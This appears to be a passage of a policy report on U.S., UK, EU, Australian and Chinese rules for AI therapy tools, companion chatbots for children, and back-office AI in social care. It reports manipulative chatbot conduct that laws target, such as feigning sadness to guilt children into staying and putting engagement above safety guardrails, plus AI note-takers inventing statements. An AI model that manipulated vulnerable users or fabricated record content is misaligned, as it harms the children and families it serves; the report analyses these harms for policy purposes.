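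Maine's law follows Illinois's more closely. Representative Amy Kuhn, a sponsor of the Maine Legislature's *LD 2082* (2026), told legislators that making therapeutic decisions, interacting with clients and generating recommendations are "core tasks" that depend on a professional's training and judgement, the Sun Journal reported.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) sets separate rules for therapists and companies, and its limits on tasks apply only to therapists. Companies may not use wording that presents their AI as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist, or that suggests a user's data has the confidentiality of therapy. If a company avoids those claims, the new law does not itself prohibit it from running a chatbot that comforts and advises distressed people, though Colorado's older rules on unlicensed practice may still apply.

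California nearly joined the states that reserve mental health tasks for licensed people. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*, Senate Bill 903 would have prohibited anyone from offering therapy through a companion chatbot, meaning one that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with its user. It would also have limited therapists much as Illinois does. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed its final votes 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but that the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

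The dispute was partly about screening. SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. The California Hospital Association's *SB 903 Assembly Business and Professions Committee Oppose Unless Amended Coalition Letter* objected that an earlier version would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom found the restrictions too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. Newsom did sign another bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licensed clinicians. California therefore has a general rule on reserved functions, but not SB 903's detailed list for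 therapy.

### Three borderline tasks

Suppose a therapist sees a client with anxiety every week, and between sessions, software asks the client to rate their mood from 0 to 10 and sends the therapist the number. This is lawful in Colorado if the therapist takes responsibility for reviewing the results, because the state's law expressly lists mood rating scales as supplementary support. It is less clear whether Illinois law allows it. Storing a score resembles record-keeping, but the Illinois definition of therapeutic communication includes direct interaction with a client to understand their emotions. Nevada's law is harder still to satisfy, because a mood check-in is difficult to describe as administrative support.

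If the client answers "2" and the software replies that this sounds like a hard day and suggests a way to cope, the therapist has let AI offer empathy and guidance, which the Act forbids in Illinois. Colorado allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a client only if the therapist takes part at the same time, so reading the exchange on Thursday morning would not be enough. Colorado's rule is still looser than the usual idea of support use, because the client may hear the AI's words before the therapist can approve them. Utah would permit the exchange, subject to its rules on disclosure and data if the product is a mental health chatbot.

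The second task is a workbook exercise in which the client writes down a worrying thought, lists the evidence for and against it, and then writes a more balanced version. The printed exercise is self-help material, which Illinois exempts if it is publicly available and does not claim to be therapy. An app that only displays the same instructions would probably be exempt too. But an app that reads the client's answers and points out evidence they have missed comes close to providing what the Illinois Act calls behavioural feedback. The Act does not specify whether "self-help materials" can include software that responds to the user.

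Colorado's law addresses this case directly by exempting tools for therapeutic homework, mood monitoring, coaching and several similar purposes if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The exemption might cover the sympathetic reply to a low mood score, although the general rule would require the therapist to be present. It is hard to apply to the workbook, because the therapist assigned the exercise to treat the client's anxiety. Whether the app "treats" a disorder may depend on how its maker describes it. The exemption also covers safety planning, in which a person at risk of suicide decides in advance what to do in a crisis, and a mistake there could matter far more than in most conversations about mood.

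The third task is drafting a treatment plan. The therapist gives the AI tool notes, receives a plan for twelve sessions, changes two of them and signs the plan. Illinois and Colorado both permit this because the therapist reviews and approves the plan. Nevada probably does not, since planning treatment goes well beyond its examples of administrative support. Utah's chatbot law does not cover the tool because the tool does not converse with the client.

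A useful treatment plan depends on the client's mental state, but the Illinois Act forbids AI to detect mental states, even if only the therapist sees the result. An AI tool can work from a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder that is already in the therapist's notes, but if it infers the disorder from a session transcript, the therapist may have broken the law before reading the plan. Neither Illinois nor Colorado specifies how thorough the therapist's review must be.

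### The access objection

Critics argue that these laws take help away from people who have no therapist. Some evidence of a shortage comes from a supporter of restrictions, Senator Steve Padilla, the sponsor of SB 903. His office's press release, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, states that nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few providers for the population. That figure does not show how many people go without care, because some people in those areas do not need a therapist and some people elsewhere cannot afford one. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) also links the growing use of AI for mental health problems to an overburdened care system.

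Without a chatbot, someone on a long waiting list may get no help at all. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear rather than analysis* argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* accepts that the Nevada and Illinois laws keep out poorly designed products, but objects that they also keep out models that developers have shown to follow accepted clinical practice.

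The laws might also push people towards general chatbots. If the maker of a therapy app leaves the state, its users still have a general chatbot on their phones. A developer that claims no therapeutic purpose may escape these laws, much as it escapes device law. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" and Colorado's focus on companies' claims make this shift more likely. Illinois would avoid it only if regulators read the Act broadly enough to cover general chatbots.

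This is a prediction, and some users might instead turn to a friend, a crisis line or nobody. Researchers could test it by comparing how often people in Illinois and a neighbouring state used general chatbots for emotional support before and after August 2025. People who did switch would be worse off only if the therapy apps were safer or more helpful than the chatbots.

One reply to the access objection is that nobody has yet shown these products to be safe and effective. A chatbot is better than nothing only if it does not make people worse, and the California committee's analysis links some companion chatbots that purported to give therapeutic advice to "tragic outcomes". (Trials of therapy chatbots bear directly on this point.)

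Lack of evidence is a good reason to forbid a treatment until evidence arrives. But the Illinois Act has no provision for permitting an AI therapist that performs well in trials, and neither does Nevada's law outside schools. Colorado exempts products that FDA has authorised or chosen not to regulate, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so an app that FDA authorised to treat depression would not qualify. Utah's comparison with the risks of human therapy leaves more room for new evidence, although it relies on suppliers to test their own products.

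Supporters of the bans also worry about two-tier care, in which wealthier patients see a therapist and poorer patients get software. Senator Judy Amabile, who sponsored Colorado's law, said in a statement from Colorado House Democrats that some AI models claim to offer low-cost care and that patients deserve "quality, human care". This concern is strongest where a clinic or insurer might replace therapists with a chatbot to save money, and weaker for people who have no access to a therapist, because the Illinois and Colorado laws do not fund new therapists. A narrower law could stop insurers from replacing therapy they already cover with chatbots, while leaving people on waiting lists free to use them.

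Another reply is that therapists are accountable, since they can lose their licence and have a legal duty of confidentiality. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, criticises platforms that offered "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Therapists also have a financial interest in these laws, as Illinois officials openly acknowledged. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a statement that the Act would protect the jobs of qualified providers as well as patients. That interest does not refute the argument about accountability, but a state can impose some of the same duties without a ban. Utah requires companies to protect users' data and fines them for violations, though this does not give each user a particular professional who knows their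 case and is accountable for the advice.

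## What may a chatbot do with a child?

Therapy laws reserve tasks for people with a licence, but most child safety laws instead restrict how a chatbot behaves towards a child, what it remembers and how long a conversation may last, whatever the subject. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts American chatbot bills by type of provision, and licensed services are only one heading beside others such as transparency and data protection. Much of what worries legislators, such as chatbots acting as friends, involves no licensed profession. A child chatting at home also has no responsible professional whose approval the law could require, so the duties fall on the company that runs the chatbot.

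New York bans particular features, California makes companies assess risks and respond to crises, and the United Kingdom regulates how companies design services and use children's data.

### New York's twelve banned features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars companies from providing "unsafe AI companion features" to users under 18. It covers any generative AI system that people write or speak to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". General chatbots appear to fit that description, although no court or regulator has yet applied it to one.

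| Subject | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Identity | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Relationship | State or imply a personal, professional or authority relationship; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt; simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
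| Memory | Use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Access to help | Encourage secrecy, self-isolation or not seeking help from professionals or suitable adults |
| Harmful content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse; produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |
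| Engagement | Put keeping the user engaged above its own safety guardrails |

New York's ban on implied relationships comes closest to a rule about professional roles. "I'm your friend", "as your therapist" and "as your teacher, I expect you to finish this" would all break it. California's law on professional titles only stops a chatbot from implying that it has a health care licence, so the chatbot could still call itself a child's coach or big sister. New York's ban covers those roles too, but it restricts only what the chatbot implies about itself. A chatbot may still explain fractions or describe a panic attack, as long as it doesn't present itself as a teacher or therapist. The law gives no test for when months of daily tutoring would imply a professional relationship if the chatbot never claims one.

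The case for these bans rests on how companion products keep their users. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites the sponsor's memo, which describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the child talking. New York's 2025 law on AI companions treated unsolicited questions about emotions as one of the defining traits of a companion. A year later the state classed the same behaviour as unsafe for minors.

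Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, ABC News, 2026). Brinsa relays the Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or illegal flattery. The law applies to features that do anything prohibited "at any point" in an interaction, so a single reply might be enough to break it. Only the attorney general can sue, and the remedies include up to $25,000 per violation.

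### The age check and the exemption for narrow tools

A company may provide the banned features only if it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and does not know the user to be a minor. A company that never checks ages therefore cannot offer them to anyone, and an adult who has not proved her age gets the same chatbot as a child. Until the attorney general's rules are in place, a company may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must then delete the information used for the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

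The law exempts a chatbot that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts businesses' internal tools. A shop's chatbot that can only track parcels is exempt. A general chatbot is not, even if a pupil only asks it about algebra, because the exemption depends on what the chatbot can discuss.

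The exemption does not mention education, so it is unclear whether a tutor that can discuss only maths would qualify. The Business Council, a New York business group, objected to this gap in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo against an earlier version, and the legislature did not fill it. If a pupil tells an algebra tutor that she wants to die, the tutor should give her a crisis number, but a tutor that can do so can arguably respond on another topic and so fails the off-topic condition. A fixed safety message may well not count as such a response, though the law has no express exception for one.

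The law as signed takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date also given by the Associated Press and by LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives the date as 1 June 2027, which does not match the enacted text. It also notes that the governor issued an approval memo. Such memos can record amendments that the legislature has agreed to pass later, so the date could still change.

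### California's duties to assess and respond

California's legislature first tried to ban companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or having sexually explicit exchanges (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He supported its aim but warned that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products, when adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. The bill's test could have had that effect because a developer can make harmful replies rare but would struggle to show that a language model could not foreseeably produce one.

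Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists three further duties towards users a company knows are minors: telling them that the chatbot is AI, suggesting a break every three hours and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

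SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces those three duties with a much longer set, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, as Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whether or not a company sells them for that purpose. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots.

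Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The company must summarise its test results, explain its methods and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. The enacted text does not provide for the annual risk assessments or punitive damages mentioned in descriptions of earlier versions.

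Once a child is using the chatbot, four default settings apply:

- The chatbot does not use past conversations in new ones, though a company may turn this memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective safeguards.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- The child can chat for at most two hours a day in total across the company's companion chatbots.

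A parent with a linked account can change each setting, and can block access altogether for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

The company must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen things. Many resemble New York's categories, such as claiming to be capable of emotion, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or praising the child out of proportion to the context. Another is trying to diagnose or treat a child's physical, mental or behavioural health, a task that therapy laws reserve for professionals. California allows this only if the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated both by FDA as a medical device and under the federal health privacy law. Illinois instead makes its exception for licensed people.

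### What happens in a crisis

Escalation means handing a case from the AI to a human when set conditions are met. Under SB 1119, every company that admits children must refer a child at risk to a crisis service. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also give the child a quick way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, notify a parent whose account is linked, or do both. It can notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so.

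A company that chooses the helpline does not have to alert a parent at that point. If it later learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The law does not require anyone at the company to read the conversation or speak to the child, so in a crisis a human might become involved only if the child presses the helpline button.

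Independent auditors will check whether companies follow these rules. The later part of the Act, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), requires a first audit by 1 January 2029, or before the company first releases a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. The company must publish a high-level summary and send a fuller one to the attorney general, who may obtain the full audit report for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so a small companion app popular with teenagers could operate for years without an audit.

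In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue, which New York's law does not allow. Brinsa points out that California's "reasonable measures" standard lets a company show a regulator its process, while compliance with New York's law depends on what the chatbot said to a particular child. A carefully tested chatbot that once told a child "I missed you" might comply with California's law but violate New York's.

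### Design codes and other national rules

The UK's data protection regulator issued the Children's Code, formally the *Age Appropriate Design Code*, in 2020. It sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use, even those meant for adults. Companies must treat the best interests of the child as a primary consideration when they design a service. They should not use children's data in ways that harm their well-being, or nudge children into giving up unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings.

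Recording when a child feels lonely and sending an affectionate message at that hour appears to be a detrimental use of the child's data. The Code provides less basis for objecting to a chatbot that sends everyone the same message at nine o'clock, because it is about personal data. It also excludes preventive and counselling services, so it may cover a general well-being app but not a chatbot that specifically offers counselling to children. Ordinary data protection law applies to both.

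The Online Safety Act 2023 has a different kind of gap, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained in an open letter in November 2024 that it covers both sites where users create chatbots for other people and AI tools that search several websites. The Act also places duties on services that publish pornography. Under Ofcom's explanation, a chatbot that talks only with its own user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography was outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would do little about a chatbot that acts as a child's closest friend, because their conversations may contain nothing illegal.

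Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes in September 2025 that cover AI companion chatbots and took effect in March 2026. They concentrate on harmful content. Providers must keep children from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and services that can produce such material may need to check users' ages. An affectionate chatbot that avoids those subjects raises few problems under the codes, though it might break several of New York's rules.

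In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for public comment. The draft required a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional companionship. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft was not binding, but its takeover clause went further than California's law, under which a company can meet its duty by linking to a helpline. Complying with the clause would also be expensive, because a provider with millions of users would need trained staff available at all hours.

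### A maths tutor and a chatbot that comforts

None of these laws forbids a chatbot from explaining a fractions exercise to a 12-year-old who asks, or requires a teacher to approve the explanation, though schools have separate rules for the products they use. The laws also don't distinguish a hint from a full solution, although that difference may matter most for what the child learns.

In New York, the difficulty is the tutor's tone and memory. The Business Council argued that "I think you did a great job on that answer" would count as a personal opinion. California's rule is easier to follow because it forbids only praise that is disproportionate to the context. New York's limit on memory probably lets a tutor recall that a pupil confuses numerators and denominators, but it would stop the tutor from recalling that she panics before tests. In California, a tutor that can discuss only maths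 is probably not a companion chatbot. But a pupil who uses a general chatbot may face the one-hour limit even if she uses it only for homework.

The rules matter more for a distressed 15-year-old who writes that her friends have stopped speaking to her. "That sounds painful. Is there an adult you could talk to?" is probably lawful in both states. Under New York's rules, "I care about you" would count as suggesting an emotion and a relationship. If the chatbot opened the next day's conversation with "Are you feeling better than yesterday?", it would be asking about her emotions unprompted and using what she said in an earlier session. New York therefore permits a kind reply but blocks most of what would turn a series of replies into a relationship, including continuity, which Kirk and colleagues list as a feature of close relationships.

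California permits more. Its law does not forbid the chatbot to comfort her every night, but the company must try to stop it from encouraging her to rely on it or claiming a special understanding of her. The time limits and the memory setting make dependence less likely, though her parents can relax both. A structured course of exercises for her depression would probably count as an attempt to treat her, so the company would need to prevent it unless the product were a regulated device. As with the therapy laws, it is hard to distinguish comfort from treatment.

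Suppose a child mentions suicide on Monday and asks on Wednesday how many painkillers are safe. A chatbot that connects the two conversations can detect the danger. California's definition of memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, so the chatbot may use Monday's remark. New York's rule has no such exception and, read literally, stops the chatbot from using the remark to protect her.

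### The objection about lost information

The Future of Privacy Forum gives a more everyday example of the same problem, which Brinsa retells. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier remark to warn the child. Supporters of the memory rule can reply that a chatbot feels like a friend because it remembers what the child confides. That is a reason to limit memory, but not to forbid safety warnings, and California's exception shows that a legislature can limit memory and still allow such warnings.

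A broader worry is that companies will withdraw useful products. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools and homework help, and that its vagueness raises First Amendment free speech concerns. The Business Council adds that poorer pupils, who may use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose most. These groups have a commercial interest in the outcome, but California's law does give companies a reason to exclude children. A company that does so has to check ages and publish how it checks them, but avoids nearly all the law's other requirements.

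Defenders can answer that the bans don't restrict factual information. SB 1119 expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and a chatbot can explain contraception or the causes of the First World War without posing as a friend. This is a good answer to the charge that the laws censor information, but a cautious company may still decide that teenagers are not worth the legal risk and block them. The number of products that close to minors in 2027 will be better evidence of how companies respond than either side's predictions.

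### Privacy and children's rights

To find out which users are children, a company may have to check everyone. The Business Council objects that this means collecting sensitive information about adults too, and risking leaks. Both states have tried to reduce these privacy risks. New York requires companies to delete the information and to offer an option that avoids government identification or preserves anonymity. Eichen and Leong explain that California relies mainly on a signal from the phone's operating system, which gives an app only the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). Where no signal is available, as on many websites, the attorney general's proposed rules would let companies estimate age from a user's face, check identity documents, or use cryptographic methods that prove only whether someone is a minor.

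Companies can also avoid the age check. In California they may apply the children's protections to everyone, and in New York they may leave out the twelve features. Either choice protects privacy, but adults would then get a chatbot that cannot remember their illness or, in New York, offer an opinion. Adults who want those features will have to prove their age in some way, and an error in estimating age from a face could lock out a 19-year-old or admit a 16-year-old.

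Other critics start from the child's rights. Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, children have rights to privacy, to seek information and to be heard, as well as to protection. An alert to parents can bring these rights into conflict. A gay teenager whose parents are hostile may confide in a chatbot because it is not part of the family, and may say nothing if it might report him. SB 1119 partly addresses this concern by barring a company from alerting a parent if that risks serious harm to the child, and the company can offer the helpline instead. But a company that knows only what the teenager has typed may not know how his parents would react. The Act also preserves whatever right parents have under California privacy law to request a child's data.

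The default limits raise a similar problem about age. A 17-year-old gets the same two hours a day as a 10-year-old, and if no parent links an account, she cannot change that even for a good reason. Under the Convention, adults should guide children in line with their evolving capacities, which suggests loosening the rules gradually as children grow up. However, a single limit is easier to enforce, and a company cannot easily judge how mature each user is. California makes some allowance for age. Its rules on memory change at 16, when parents also lose the power to block access. It could also relax the time limits at 16 without asking companies to assess anyone's maturity.

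## Does keeping AI in the back office protect the people being served?

Child safety laws mostly deal with a child who is alone with a chatbot. A school, council or charity has staff, so it can have them use the AI and keep it away from the people being served. This prevents some harms. A child cannot grow attached to software that only writes up her social worker's notes, and a benefit claimant cannot follow bad advice from a program that never addresses him. But a court may later use those notes to decide where the child lives, so an error in them can harm her even if she never uses the AI.

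### How institutions divide the work

England's product safety standards for schools and colleges, *Generative AI* (updated in January 2026), set fewer requirements for products that only teachers use than for products that learners use. Both must meet standards on security, privacy, intellectual property, testing, governance and manipulation. Products that learners use must also filter harmful content, alert staff to signs of distress, and protect pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development.

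Unlike the American chatbot laws, the standards distinguish between hints and full solutions. A tutoring product should start with hints or partial steps and "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". The stated reason is the risk of "cognitive deskilling, or long-term developmental harm". The product should also avoid phrases such as "I think", enforce time limits that pupils can't bypass, and notify the school's safeguarding lead of worrying patterns. A chatbot company has no equivalent member of staff who is responsible for the child's safety and can go and find the child.

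Lighter rules make sense for a tool that helps a teacher write a worksheet, because the teacher is not the one learning. They make less sense for marking, because a wrong mark could put a pupil in a lower set. The standards do not list tools that "automate the marking of student work" as learner-facing, although their lists are open-ended.

In children's social care, Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland allows AI to record and write up almost any meeting, including a conversation with a child about school. Its chief social work officer, Stephen Morgan, explained the policy in CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Morgan calls the tool, Magic Notes, "a Dictaphone and a typist", and the council does not ask it to analyse or group the data. The social worker must edit every note and take responsibility for it before copying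 it into the case system, and a manager checks that records are individual to the family. The aim is to reduce paperwork, which drives people out of the profession.

The tool does more than a typist would. Morgan also describes it producing a list of actions from a supervision meeting, which involves selecting which remarks count as actions.

The Trevor Project, an American crisis service for LGBTQ+ young people, introduced a simulator in 2021 in which AI plays a distressed teenager so that trainee counsellors can practise. It has also used a language model to estimate which of the people waiting are at highest risk, so that counsellors can answer them first. It presents both tools as support for its human counsellors, who hold the real conversations. The simulator affects callers only through counsellors' training, but the ranking affects them immediately, because a teenager whom the model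 wrongly rates as low risk waits longer. If nobody approves the ranking, the AI is acting directly on callers, even though it never speaks to them.

Signpost, an information service for displaced people led by the International Rescue Committee, has tested generative AI as a drafting tool for its moderators, who review an answer before it goes to the person who asked. There is good reason for this review, because a refugee who receives the wrong asylum deadline may have no chance to correct the mistake. But the AI's words still reach the refugee if the moderator approves them, so whether the review catches a wrong deadline depends on whether the moderator knows the right one or looks it up.

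### The European Union's version

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their purpose, whether or not they interact directly with the people they affect. Annex III lists these purposes, which include evaluating what pupils have learned and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must meet several requirements, including ones on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

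Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data and classifying documents.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
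- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate matters such as their health, behaviour or finances. A program that sorts benefit claims by type of form could therefore be exempt, but one that scores claimants to help decide who keeps a benefit could not, even if an official made every decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, confirm that human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

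Summaries are harder to classify. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, count text and speech processing, for example, as preparatory work, and polishing the tone of a finished document as improving human work. Yet an official who reads a two-page summary instead of a 200-page file may decide differently because of what the summary omits. The Cuatrecasas law firm reports that the draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of all four conditions, and that a system loses the exemption if it is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This seems the right test, but the provider is the first to apply it and has a commercial reason to find that its own product is only preparatory.

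Much of social work may fall outside the high-risk class because Annex III does not name child protection. A tool that writes notes about a child would count as high-risk only if its purpose fell under another heading, such as deciding who is eligible for a public service.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that used a widower's loneliness to sell him a ruinous loan might break this rule. The ban does little for a child with an error in her file, because the error misleads her social worker and nobody has exploited the child.

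The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The regulation also banned using AI to create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content, with effect from 2 December 2026. Until December 2027, a European benefits office can score claimants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection law still applies.

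### The doll in the court report

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report meant to help the Children's Court decide what protection a young child needed. Police had charged the child's parents with sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had removed the child from their care under interim orders. The state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

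One part of the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part counted the same doll in the parents' favour, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

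The worker said that ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional, for instance by turning bullet points into full paragraphs, and that they checked and modified its output. By that account, the worker used AI to improve the wording of text a human had already written, which is close to one of the AI Act's exempt tasks. But the finished report also contained a judgement about the parents that OVIC concluded no human practitioner could reasonably be expected to have made.

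The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, including in court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The true number could be higher or lower, because the unit also had wider problems with its practice and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from a person. ChatGPT use did not seem to have distorted the assessment of risk as badly in any of the other cases, and OVIC reached the same view of the nine samples it examined.

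Managers knew very little about how staff used ChatGPT. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13 per cent of the workforce, had opened its website in the second half of 2023. The department could see the visits but not what anyone typed. When it emailed these employees to ask for examples of constructive use, ten replied.

In guidance issued in October 2023, the department had told staff not to enter client information into AI tools and to avoid using them for sensitive matters, including child protection queries. It also told staff to weigh the benefits and risks for themselves. OVIC thought guidance was not enough in child protection, so it ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools for their work and to block the websites until 5 November 2026. Cyber Daily reported that OVIC had not ruled out such tools permanently.

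That period has now ended, but the privacy rules have not changed. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (June 2026) warns that entering personal information into a public AI tool may breach state privacy principles. It also treats any personal information the tool generates as newly collected, so an agency is responsible for the accuracy of a sentence about a parent even if no employee wrote it.

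A model from 2026 would be less likely to contradict itself about the doll, but it would still have only the information the worker typed in. If the worker left out how the father had used the doll, even an excellent model might list it among the toys.

### What transcription tools write in the file

Councils have since moved from public chatbots to purpose-built tools that record a conversation and draft the official document from it. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 UK local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. For a study of these tools published in February 2026, the institute's researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

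Most of the social workers liked the tools, but even the enthusiasts had seen errors. Two other studies help explain where such errors come from. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) tested an open-source speech recognition system on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI tools that write up medical consultations.

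| Error | Example | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The record mentions suicidal thoughts that nobody discussed (Ada Lovelace Institute) | An unnecessary crisis response, or a lasting label |
| Lost emphasis | The weather and the family's pets crowd out the parents' fights (Ada Lovelace Institute) | The next reader misses why the child is distressed |
| Wrong person | Another person's name appears in the record (Ada Lovelace Institute) | Staff attribute an act or a remark to the wrong adult |
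| Plan recorded as fact | A heart test that staff were still arranging appears as done (*One note in three*) | Nobody arranges the test |
| Misheard word | "Gum" becomes "gun" (Harrington and colleagues) | A harmless remark looks like a threat |

Oliver Bruff, who presented the Institute's findings at the CELCIS webinar, also described a problem with tone. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it. This matters because people who grew up in care often ask to read their files as adults.

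Speech recognition may make more errors on a home visit than in the laboratory. Harrington and colleagues used good microphones in a quiet room, with one speaker per recording, and errors still made up around 10% of the transcripts. Most of the substituted words changed the meaning. When speech was too unclear for the researchers to make out, the system still wrote something 83% of the time. The men recorded had regional accents, which speech recognition handles less well, so a council could expect a different error rate with other speakers. Errors would probably be more common with a family who had a strong accent and a toddler and television making noise in the background.

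The Institute's study cannot show how often AI errors remain in official records. No participant admitted to leaving any in their own records, but some had noticed what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. Councils expect the social worker to check each document, but some read the draft for two minutes and paste it into the system, while others check line by line, which can take so long that they save no time. Parker points out that a social worker who reads one summary at a time may spot a false statement but miss a slight, persistent gender bias, because no single document reveals it.

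Councils also disagree about when to use the tools. Bruff reported that some ban them for statutory work (duties set by law), and that some police forces ban them from joint meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. Dumfries and Galloway instead started with its adult protection team, partly because that team's work was statutory and complex.

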